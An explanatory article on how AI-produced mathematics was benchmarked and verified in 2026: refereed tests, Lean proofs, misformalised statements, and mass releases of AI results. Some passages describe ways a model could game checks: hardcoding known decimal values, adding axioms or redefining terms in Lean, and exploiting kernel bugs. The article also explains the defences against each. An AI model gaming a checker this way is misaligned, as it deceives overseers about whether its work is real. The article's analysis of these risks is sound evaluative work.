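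Grading also required judgement. One problem asked for which probabilities a certain inequality holds. Its human authors had proved the inequality only for probabilities up to 10<sup>−46</sup>, and suspected that a full answer would be very hard. ProofCouncil did not find their result, but it proved the inequality for other values, including some that appeared to be new. All three referees passed this answer with minor revisions. A program comparing it with the human solution would probably have marked it wrong.

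### Marks for declining to answer

Checking a wrong proof takes referees' time, but on an ordinary test a wrong proof scores the same as no proof. The third batch, in October 2026, used negative marks to discourage wrong proofs. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the correctness scale as −1 to 1. A solution passed if its referees' average score was at least 0.5, and a declined problem scored 0.

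Suppose a right proof scored 1, a wrong one −1, and declining to answer 0. A system with a 40% chance of being right would score 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average by submitting, so it would do better to decline. If wrong proofs scored 0, submitting could never lower its score. Penalizing wrong proofs addresses the complaint by Kalai and colleagues that most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance.

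First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes ten new problems, this time with human proofs of up to 12 pages, and separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. These are the correctness results for the five systems:

| System | Main model | Problems passed |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and its Pro version | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
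| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege, which Anthropic provided, declined five of the ten problems and passed three of the five it attempted. That 60% pass rate was no better than GPT-6 Astra's 70% on all ten. Declining left the referees with five fewer solutions to check, but five attempts are too few to tell whether Siege was good at choosing which problems to decline. The systems also used different models, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the new marking scheme.

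First Proof (2026), the organisers' announcement of the results, reports that at least one system solved each of the ten problems. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36, both well below the corresponding runs in June. Humanize was the only system built on an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers anyone can download. It cost about $2,000 to run, but all its submissions contained major errors.

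A harness does not always improve on its underlying model. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra and passed fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone.

Citations had improved substantially since the second batch, but First Proof reports that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. However, a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average marks for exposition.

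GPT-6 Astra passed two more problems than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had in June, though the problems were different. A system that could solve half of all such problems would still pass at least seven out of ten about 17% of the time. The cheaper runs and better citations suggest that the systems improved, but the two scores alone are weak evidence of how much.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Every First Proof problem had a known human solution, usually a complete one, and the proof was short. Adamczewski and Bloom instead used unsolved problems for FrontierMath Erdős, a test published in September 2026. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems then open on his website. He looked for the most interesting and difficult ones, and included only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

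Each system had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. It had one attempt, a budget of $300 and up to 72 hours. It could use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, but not the internet. Lean checked the proofs, so the test didn't need an answer key or referees.

GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. Two older OpenAI models and two of Anthropic's Claude Fable models resolved none.

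One of the two questions was about colouring graphs so that linked points have different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that an infinite graph could need infinitely many colours even if every finite part could be made two-colourable by deleting very few links. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that if the permitted number of deletions grows slowly enough, the graph never needs more than three colours.

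The test used a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, but the software calculated its spending using another model's prices. GPT-6 Astra's real prices were about twice as high, so attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545–572. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore counted only solutions that cost $300 or less at the real prices. This excluded a $405 disproof of a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem".

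They also reran GPT-6 Astra with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, it resolved five conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 each. The main test had cost about $10,000 per conjecture resolved.

The repeated attempts show that the 3% is an average over problems of very different difficulty. GPT-6 Astra resolved the colouring question in all six attempts and the other conjecture from the main test in all four. It resolved two more conjectures in one attempt out of three. It failed in all 172 completed attempts at another 56 conjectures, but that is only about three attempts each. A system with a 20% chance of success would fail three times in a row about half the time, so GPT-6 Astra may be able to resolve some of the 56 with more attempts.

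### From 94% to 3%

Models had reached 94% on the original FrontierMath by September 2026, according to an October 2026 review of AI forecasts by the writer Benjamin Todd. Its mathematics problems are also difficult, but it has an answer key, so a program can grade the final answers.

Formalisation is one of several causes of the gap between 94% and 3%. On the original test, a model can score by giving a correct final answer, even if its reasoning is incomplete. On FrontierMath Erdős, it needs a complete proof that Lean accepts. A model may find a sound argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean, particularly if the argument uses a standard theorem that Lean's mathematical library lacks. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their scores may substantially understate mathematical ability for this reason. To measure the effect, experts would have to check the unfinished work for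 sound arguments.

The budget also matters, but it seems to explain only a small part of the gap. Spending roughly ten times as much on GPT-6 Astra raised the number of resolved conjectures from two to five (3% to 7%). The extra attempts were not systematic, so a much larger budget or a better harness might raise the number further.

The choice of problems probably matters more. Bloom selected problems that people had failed to solve and that were still open after AI systems had solved several others, whereas a problem with an answer key is solvable by definition. GPT-6 Astra's results on First Proof support this explanation. It passed seven of ten problems that had short but unpublished human proofs, at a total cost of $36. First Proof accepted proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of problem difficulty. But a model that can usually solve problems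 with known short proofs can still fail on nearly all of the important open ones.

Many open problems are much easier than the ones Bloom selected, so the 3% does not estimate the chance that GPT-6 Astra will solve an arbitrary open problem. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier study in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching system on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Their success rate was also about 3%, but they used whatever statements volunteers had already formalised, including variants and parts of problems. The nine resolved statements came from seven problems, only four of which they unambiguously resolved.

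### Problems with an answer a program can test

Other tests use problems whose answer is an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a graph with a required property, so they need neither referees nor formal proofs. HorizonMath contains 101 such problems, and *FrontierMath: Open Problems* contains 50.

Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems cannot take this form because they require proving a general statement. Producing one graph with a property, for example, does not prove that every graph of that kind has it.

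A successful check may also fall short of a proof. Some HorizonMath problems ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can compute only approximately. The checker compares the formula with the number to many decimal places, but close agreement can be a coincidence. For instance, *e*<sup>π√163</sup> agrees with a whole number to twelve decimal places but is not one. HorizonMath describes accepted formulas as conjectures until someone proves them.

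A model can also try to pass by writing the known decimal value into its answer, or by having the computer search for a number that fits. HorizonMath uses a model judge to reject such answers, which brings back some of the uncertainty that a numerical check was meant to avoid. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* has a separate checking program for each problem, and these can be faulty too. In July 2026 its organisers removed two problems because their checkers could not identify correct solutions reliably enough.

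Some of the required objects may not exist. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* estimates that 10–40% of its problems are unsolvable. On a set of 50, a perfect system would solve only 30 to 45, and nobody would know which of its failures were unavoidable. FrontierMath Erdős mostly avoids this difficulty because a system can score by disproving a conjecture. A system still could not score on a conjecture that can be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's basic assumptions.

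### The cost of referees, and models as substitutes

Referees can grade a much wider range of mathematics than these programs can, but their grading takes a lot of time. The 30 referees for First Proof's second batch met for two days. If all of them worked both days, they spent 60 working days on 39 solutions, or about a day and a half on each. This excludes the time other experts spent checking the human solutions beforehand and the time the editors spent reaching final verdicts. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the organisers have to repeat the grading for every new system.

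Some solutions took particularly long to judge. One of ProofCouncil's solutions depended on a fact about matroids, which are abstract versions of independence in linear algebra. The fact was wrongly presented as a known result from the literature. The referees thought it was probably true and spent a lot of time trying to prove it. They debated whether the gap called for major revisions or rejection, and the final verdict was rejection.

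Model judges would be much cheaper. Jiang and colleagues, based mainly at UCLA, built Ansatz, a system in which some models write proofs and a separate model checks them. On the second-batch problems, the checker accepted complete proofs for nine and a partial result for the tenth. The nine included Guth's problem, on which the referees had rejected every competing solution.

This looks much better than the six problems that ProofCouncil passed in June, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable because a model accepted Ansatz's proofs, while experts accepted ProofCouncil's. Ansatz also continued some searches over several sessions, while the competing systems had at most 24 hours. These results don't show how well model judges agree with referees, because the two didn't grade the same proofs.

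The third batch doesn't provide it either. Ansatz's checker accepted proofs of exactly the nine problems that ProofCouncil had passed. This overlap may show that both systems could handle the same problems, but they wrote different proofs, and Jiang and colleagues say that no expert has graded Ansatz's.

The experiments show that the choice of model judge matters. When the models that wrote the arguments also reviewed them, they rejected only 3 of 831 submissions. A fresh model then examined 206 of the accepted ones and rejected 20, or about 10%. Its objections overturned a claimed solution to the heat-equation problem. The 206 were not a random sample, so the true share of bad arguments could be higher or lower, and the fresh model may also have made mistakes.

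The refereed tests offer some indirect evidence about automatic checking. The harnesses in the second batch tried to check their citations, but the referees still found many missing or wrong. In the third batch, ProofCouncil produced more correct proofs and better citations than GPT-6 Astra alone, so some combination of repeated attempts and automatic checking evidently helped. A model is therefore useful for improving a proof before experts see it, but these results do not show that it can replace an expert who notices that the hardest step is missing.

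## What a machine-checked proof settles and what it leaves to people

First Proof's referees sometimes found the phrase "standard arguments" where the hardest step of a proof should have been. A Lean proof cannot leave that step out, because a program checks every step. But people still have to decide whether the formal statement matches what they meant, and they may still need a lot of work to understand why it is true.

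### How Lean checks a proof

Adding zero to a natural number leaves it unchanged. In Lean, this theorem and its proof fit on one line:

`theorem add_nothing (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl`

The name `add_nothing` is arbitrary. After it comes the statement that *n* + 0 equals *n* for any natural number *n*. The proof is whatever follows `:=`, here the single word `rfl`.

The statement gets its meaning from Lean's definitions of natural numbers and addition. Lean defines addition by two rules: *n* + 0 is *n*, and *n* + (*k* + 1) is one more than *n* + *k*. The proof is `rfl`, which works when the two sides are identical once Lean has applied the definitions. Lean's *kernel*, the small program that checks every proof, applies the first rule, gets *n* = *n* and accepts the proof.

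The kernel would reject `rfl` as a proof of 0 + *n* = *n*, although the equation looks just as obvious. Neither rule applies until we know whether *n* is zero. The proof needs induction, which checks the case of zero and then shows that each later case follows from the one before.

Research proofs work the same way but are much longer. People and AI systems usually write commands that produce the elementary steps, and the kernel checks the result. Most proofs also use Mathlib, a shared library with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

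Every proof also rests on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. The usual three are that equivalent statements are equal, that mathematicians can treat related objects as one (as we do with 1/2 and 2/4), and that they can choose an element from each of infinitely many sets at once. An author could cheat by adding an axiom that asserts the theorem, or could honestly leave a gap marked `sorry`, which Lean also treats as an axiom. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so both are easy to spot.

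The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about repeatedly halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check one part of a definition. An independent checker, nanoda, did check that part, but a week-old version had a different bug, and the false proof passed both that version and the kernel. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

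Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided the underlying set theory is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. A bug in the compiler, which turns con-leche's code into something a computer can run, could still cause an error, so Breitner had AI translate con-leche into another programming language that uses a different compiler.

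Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an AI system try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to, though some people worry that a system will look for such bugs instead of proving the theorem.

### What an outside checker confirms

A Lean file can run code while it is being processed, so it could interfere with its own check. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones and recommends a separate program called Comparator for checking them.

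Comparator starts with a trusted copy of the statement. As Adamczewski and Bloom describe it, the program processes the trusted copy and the submission in isolation from the rest of the computer. It then confirms that:

- the submission proves exactly the trusted statement
- every definition behind the statement is the same in both
- the proof uses only the permitted axioms
- the kernel accepts the whole proof when it checks it again from the beginning.

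Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, shows why the definitions matter. If a submission redefined "prime" to mean any positive whole number, the conjecture would read the same but have a trivial proof. Comparator would reject the submission because its definition of "prime" differs from the trusted one.

A user of Comparator still has to trust the kernel, Comparator itself and the barrier that isolates the submission. They also have to trust the statement being proved, which Comparator takes as given.

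A valid proof can easily be described as proving more than it does. In *The Footprint Moved*, the website Artificial Wasteland reports auditing 26 of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of the files, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

### Does the statement say what people meant?

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is 3 or more. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, though nobody could prove it.

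A *misformalisation* is a formal statement that does not mean the same thing as the original. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily experts produce them. Over ten months, the team wrote Lean statements by hand for the main results of 50 papers from this leading mathematics journal, and reviewed each statement. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra search for errors. The audits found mistakes in the formalisations of 11 papers.

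For another seven, the audits found that the published theorem itself lacked an assumption and was false as written. One theorem bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log *ℓ*, where *ℓ* is a whole number, but omits the condition that *ℓ* must be at least 2. If *ℓ* is 1, the logarithm is zero and the bound fails. Nearly all of these slips were trivial, and specialists would probably have filled in the missing assumption without noticing.

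After expert review, 22% of the 50 statements contained a mistake, and most of the 50 were among the easier ones. Mathlib already had every definition needed for 36 of them. Browning and colleagues formalised only 3 of the 100 papers in the middle and next-hardest of their five difficulty categories, and none of the hardest 30.

The audits also count in AI's favour, because the models found mistakes that the human reviewers had missed. Nobody has reported another misformalisation in the set since its release.

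Browning and colleagues also cite Formal Conjectures, a public library of 3,604 formal statements, most of them open problems. Its maintainers had merged 511 corrections by October 2026, or about one for every seven statements. This isn't an error rate, because one statement may need several corrections and others may contain undiscovered mistakes. Of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, 50 come from this library.

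Proving a statement partly tests whether it was written correctly. If the statement is accidentally false, like the short version of Fermat's Last Theorem, no valid proof exists. But a statement can also be easier to prove than its author intended, and then a proof gives false reassurance.

Some statements are too long for anyone to check at a glance. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of the theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. He considered the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right.

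The Lean code may also cover only part of a paper. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Buzzard counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

Mistakes in definitions can spread to everything that uses them. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

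### Can models review the statements?

*LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 197 pairs of informal and formal statements from 18 Lean projects. The two statements did not match in 110 of the pairs. The team had searched the projects' histories for likely errors, so this share does not show how common mismatches are.

One faulty statement concerned a sequence of random steps, each averaging zero given everything that had happened before. The formal version also required each step to be known in advance. A step that is already known and averages zero must be zero, so the theorem covered only sequences in which every step was zero.

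The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% of the pairs correctly. It missed 21 of the 110 mismatches and raised 12 false alarms. With a more detailed prompt, it missed 8 of the 109 mismatches on which it gave a usable answer, but raised 39 false alarms.

Suppose the model were as accurate as it was with the simpler prompt on a set of 100 statements, 22 of them wrong, as in the Annals set before the audits. It would pass about 4 of the wrong statements and 67 of the right ones, so about 6% of those it passed would be wrong. That makes the model useful for deciding which statements people should check first, but its passing a famous result would be a weak reason to trust that result.

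The scores may also overstate the models' ability. GPT-6 Astra proposed the reference answers, and a person judged only the cases it was unsure about. A model can reach a correct verdict through bad mathematics. In one case, GPT-6.1 Sol correctly reported a mismatch but dismissed the actual reason for it with a false claim about algebra.

Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026), in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, replayed the histories of nine human Lean projects, repeatedly asked three AI systems to take the next step, and compared their choices with what people had done. Between 59% and 92% of the definitions the AI systems modified contained a `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, compared with 19% of those people modified. People were also at least eight times as likely to delete something, and worked more on the densely connected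 middle of a proof.

Filling marked gaps is a reasonable response to such a vague request, and the study did not measure whether the resulting statements were faithful. It suggests that a project left to these systems would get less of the reorganising that can make a proof easier to follow. The study tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and newer models may behave differently.

### Navier–Stokes: the theorem and the paper

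On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, or "blow up," in finite time under an outside force. The company released a paper in ordinary mathematical language and a Lean proof.

The dispute that followed was about whether the Lean code matched the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, accept that the code shows the theorem to be correct. They object that it does not show the written proof to be correct, because some intermediate results differ between the two.

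One lemma in the paper bounds a function's first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem uses *m* + 5, so it assumes more and is a weaker result. The functions have derivatives of every order, which may be why the weaker version was enough for the final theorem. But a mathematician who wanted to use the paper's lemma elsewhere could not rely on the Lean check.

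Bastounis and colleagues also show that ChatGPT can turn a wrong proof into a valid Lean proof. They asked it to translate an argument that *x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup>. The theorem is true, and ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof of it using the correct factors, (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup>(*x* + 1), so Lean never checked the faulty argument.

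They also argue that translating every possible mathematical text faithfully is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. This rules out a perfect translator, but people can still compare one paper with its Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues made this comparison for parts of OpenAI's paper, and they do not claim that its written proof is wrong.

### The Riemann hypothesis: certified before anyone could explain it

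The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude. The release consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note that did not contain the argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof.

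The statement was the easier part to confirm, because it was already in Mathlib and experts had examined it long before the proof existed. The zeta function's value at 1 had needed care. The function is undefined there, but Lean requires functions to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. If that value had been zero, an early version of the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Fukui (2026) recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that David Loeffler and Michael Stoll showed the value to be about −0.98. The current statement excludes 1.

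Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Dozens of people processed the code successfully, and several kernels, including con-leche, accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found only Lean's three standard axioms.

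The release also includes a proof of a generalisation to related functions called Dirichlet *L*-functions, with statements written for the release. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through these statements clause by clause. In two of them, changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" would have made the statement cover actual zeros that break the rule. People need to read new statements like these afresh because, unlike the main one, they have not already had years of scrutiny.

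Understanding the proof has taken longer. Alpöge wrote in a note that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument and did not want to post an enormous unreadable document. By November 25 there was a 112,827-line version, about 150 times shorter than the original. In a 265-page working guide written with three AI systems, Rubinstein reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses, which the guide does not prove. Three days after the certification, three mathematicians proposed a Polymath project, an open online collaboration whose goals included a human-readable proof.

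Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who writes as an outsider to mathematics, calls this gap an "understanding debt". Mathematicians can know that the hypothesis is true without closing the gap, but they need to close it to use the ideas on other problems.

### Is a correct answer enough?

Terence Tao has asked how comfortable people would be with an AI-produced cancer treatment that had a formal certificate of correctness and had passed a phase 3 trial, if nobody understood how the AI had found it. Critics replied that a patient with stage 4 cancer would of course take it.

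The computer scientist Jessica Hullman discusses the exchange in *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026). She argues that defenders of understanding lose the argument if they treat it as a pleasant state of mind, separate from the cure. Understanding matters because something may go wrong. The system might have passed the trial by exploiting a weakness in it, and if nobody can explain a claim, there is nobody to consult when it fails.

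The critics are right that a patient with no better option should care mainly about whether the treatment works, and a successful trial is good evidence that it does. Doctors already prescribe some drugs, such as lithium, without fully knowing how they work.

But Hullman's worry is also sound, and it is the same problem as a model that learns to exploit a checker. A trial might measure whether tumours shrink within six months. A treatment that shrank them but damaged the heart years later would pass, and someone who understood how the treatment worked would be more likely to think of examining the heart. The formal certificate would not help, because it could cover only what someone had managed to state formally about the drug.

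If the formal statement is right and the kernels are sound, a machine-checked theorem, unlike a drug, will not fail later in some untested case.

### Mathematics as the best case

Jay Kruer thinks we can infer little about most other work from results like these. In *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, Kruer calls pure mathematics the absolute best case for AI, because the theorem's statement already specifies precisely what the system must produce. Mathematicians have examined that statement for decades, and Lean was built to resist cheating.

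Elsewhere, somebody has to write the specification. Kruer argues that this takes people who know both the subject and how to specify things rigorously, and that such people are rare. Specification can also take more effort than the work itself. By his anecdotal estimate, a typical processor project has about three engineers specifying and testing the design for each one creating it.

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, an earlier landmark, took 20 person-years. Proving things about software evidently takes much less work than it used to, so the benefits extend beyond mathematics.

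In one of Anthropic's examples, the proofs show that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Almost every program should have that property, so nobody has to work out a new specification for each library. But the proofs leave much else open, such as whether the output is correct. A program that compresses files could return the wrong file every time without making a memory error.

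The project therefore weakens Kruer's claim that mathematics is exceptional but supports Kruer's point about specifications. AI can now do much of the proving when a precise requirement already exists or when one requirement fits many programs. For a theory of Alzheimer's disease, someone would first have to state formally what counts as explaining the disease, and specialists do not agree on that.

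## How experts checked the results that AI companies released

Most of the AI proofs that made headlines in 2026 are like medical case reports. A report on a single patient can show that a drug is able to cause a rare reaction, but not how often it does. Similarly, a company chose the problems, ran a model that outsiders could not use, and announced what had worked. The value of these releases as evidence depends largely on who then checked the results, how long that took, and what nobody checked.

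### Nine mathematicians for one disproof

If 100 points form a ten-by-ten grid with neighbours one unit apart, 180 pairs of points are exactly one unit apart. A large square grid of *n* points has almost 2*n* such pairs. Erdős knew of arrangements with slightly more pairs, and conjectured that none has many more. His proposed limit was *n*<sup>1+*o*(1)</sup>, where *o*(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Disproving this required ever larger arrangements with at least *n*<sup>1+*c*</sup> pairs, where *c* is a fixed number above zero, however small.

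An unreleased OpenAI model disproved a mathematical conjecture in May 2026. The disproof used a construction from algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the ordinary fractions (Liu, 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). Nine mathematicians, with expertise in both number theory and combinatorics, verified the argument and published an explanation of it the same month. Days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model had independently found a slightly weaker disproof, which makes it less likely that the first was a fluke.

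Other mathematicians soon used the ideas. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five papers that, by August, had followed from the disproof. One disproves the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, roughly the claim that a set of numbers cannot have both few different sums and few different products. Two of its four authors, Thomas Bloom and Will Sawin, were among the nine who had checked the original argument.

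Few AI results have received as much attention as this argument, which nine specialists verified and explained.

### Ten results with Lean proofs

On August 1, OpenAI released ten more results, found by an early version of its Astra model. People used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result. Outsiders could therefore learn whether the proofs were valid without waiting for a panel of experts, although someone still had to confirm that the formal statements matched the intended results.

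The complaints that followed were about credit. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes how experts went through the nearly 250 pages over the following days. One result improved the best limit on how densely balls can fill a space with 1,000 or more dimensions. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said the proof depended on an argument that was presented as new but had first appeared in a 2016 paper by him and a collaborator. He argued that OpenAI had effectively plagiarised the work.

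Another result answered a long-standing question in group theory: whether every group is *sofic*, meaning that simpler groups can approximate it in a particular way. The model constructed a group that isn't. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge found that the key step combined ideas from two papers, from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the later paper, nevertheless called the result "creative and at the same time elementary."

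Fournier-Facio thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper, but he blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI had announced that nobody had made progress on the problems' main result for at least a decade, and later changed the wording. Liu also reports a suspicion among researchers in the field that key ideas may have come from their unpublished work. This is much harder to check than a missing citation, because nobody can find the earlier idea by searching the literature.

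OpenAI also said that finding the ten solutions cost roughly $2,000. But it called the ten a selection and did not say how many other problems the model had tried. On FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra cost about $10,000 for each conjecture it resolved, including the cost of failed attempts. Because the problems were different, comparing the two figures doesn't show how much OpenAI's may understate the cost, but it illustrates how much including failures can matter.

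### 722 manuscripts at once

OpenAI began training another internal model on August 28. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, by September 21 the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems and produced the Navier–Stokes result. On October 6 the company released the model's work all at once, in 722 manuscripts that fall into 372 families of related results.

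OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average effort at the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI maths release* that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems.

One manuscript surveyed in *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) claims that five colours are not enough to colour every point of the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. Others claim to settle the Unique Games Conjecture, an influential statement about which problems computers can solve even approximately, and to find a faster limit for multiplying large tables of numbers.

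If each family answers one problem, about 9% of the 4,000 attempts led to a released result. Liu notes that about half of the release was still unverified when it came out, so the 9% can't be treated as a success rate. We would learn little even from a verified 9% unless we knew how hard the other problems were, because a list with many obscure but easy questions would produce a higher figure than a list of famous conjectures.

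OpenAI had sought advice on how to release the results. It approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board, but they and the company agreed to form an independent group instead. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, or AGMAI, has nine unpaid members and is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It advises companies but has no power over their decisions.

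The group asked mathematicians what responsible release would mean and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) distinguishes between papers that a mathematician fully understands, which should go through the usual process of peer review and talks, and papers that nobody yet understands. Most of its advice concerns the second kind. OpenAI followed some of it:

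| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| No testing of advanced problems on private models | Used a private model, but said it was working to release it |
| A repository that no AI lab controls | Used its own GitHub repository while exploring alternatives |
| A summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Published ten summaries |
| The number of comparable problems that the model failed to solve | Reported about 4,000 attempts in all |
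| Lean proofs as far as possible | Published Lean proofs of many results |

Reporting the number of attempts was an improvement on August, because it gave outsiders some idea of how many had failed. AGMAI had also asked companies to explain how they chose the problems, to search the literature for earlier versions of the ideas, and to pay for the work of understanding the proofs. OpenAI promised to fund workshops and conferences to support that work. AGMAI wanted existing nonprofit institutions, not the AI labs, to decide who would get such money.

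### Errors in the first few days

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), all three were withdrawn because of the same sign error, a plus in place of a minus or the reverse. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. When manuscripts share a construction like this, one error can invalidate several of them, so a large release is more fragile than the number of papers suggests. Xie lists other manuscripts that rely on unverified ones.

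Liu counts fourteen revised manuscripts in the same few days. Together with the withdrawals, that makes 17 of 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. The true share of faulty manuscripts could be much higher, because this figure depends on how many people had read them. OpenAI acknowledged that results without a Lean proof might have problems, and promised to fix any problems quickly and keep every earlier version public.

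Buzzard's count showed that a Lean proof did not always cover a paper's main theorem. Xie looked at 38 families, chosen because their problems are prominent, and initially labelled 19 as having a formal proof of the headline result. Xie based two of those labels on a partial inspection and did not run any of the Lean code. The repository's catalogue marked the review status of its formal proofs as "unchecked."

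### An AI program as referee

Another AI system, OSVerify, did some of the checking. In this open-source program, one agent breaks a proof into pieces and proposes possible errors. A second agent examines each one and classifies it as not real, minor or substantial. The design relies on the idea that a model which overlooks an error may still recognise it when directed to the right place.

OSVerify used GPT-6 Astra and found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. These included work on unit distances in the plane and on a four-dimensional version of the Kakeya problem, which asks how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction. Liu reports that OpenAI's internal review had missed the mistakes, that experts confirmed them, and that the main conclusions still held after the preprints were revised.

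Liu helped make OSVerify and encourages mathematicians to use it, and so has an interest in these results. That makes the experts' confirmation of the errors important, because readers don't have to rely on the program alone. But Liu does not explain how the team chose the 11 preprints or how many false alarms the program raised, so errors in all 11 don't imply errors in all 722. The 11 also concern central problems, whose proofs may be longer and more complicated than most.

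Tests on solutions already known to be right or wrong better show how far an accepted proof can be trusted. OSVerify's makers tested it on 94 solutions to First Proof problems, of which 59 were wrong. They set the program to reject no more than 5% of the right solutions, and ran it on a weak model to imitate the difficulty of checking proofs at the limit of a model's ability. OSVerify accepted 42% of the wrong solutions, while a vote among 16 ordinary verdicts from the same model accepted 64%.

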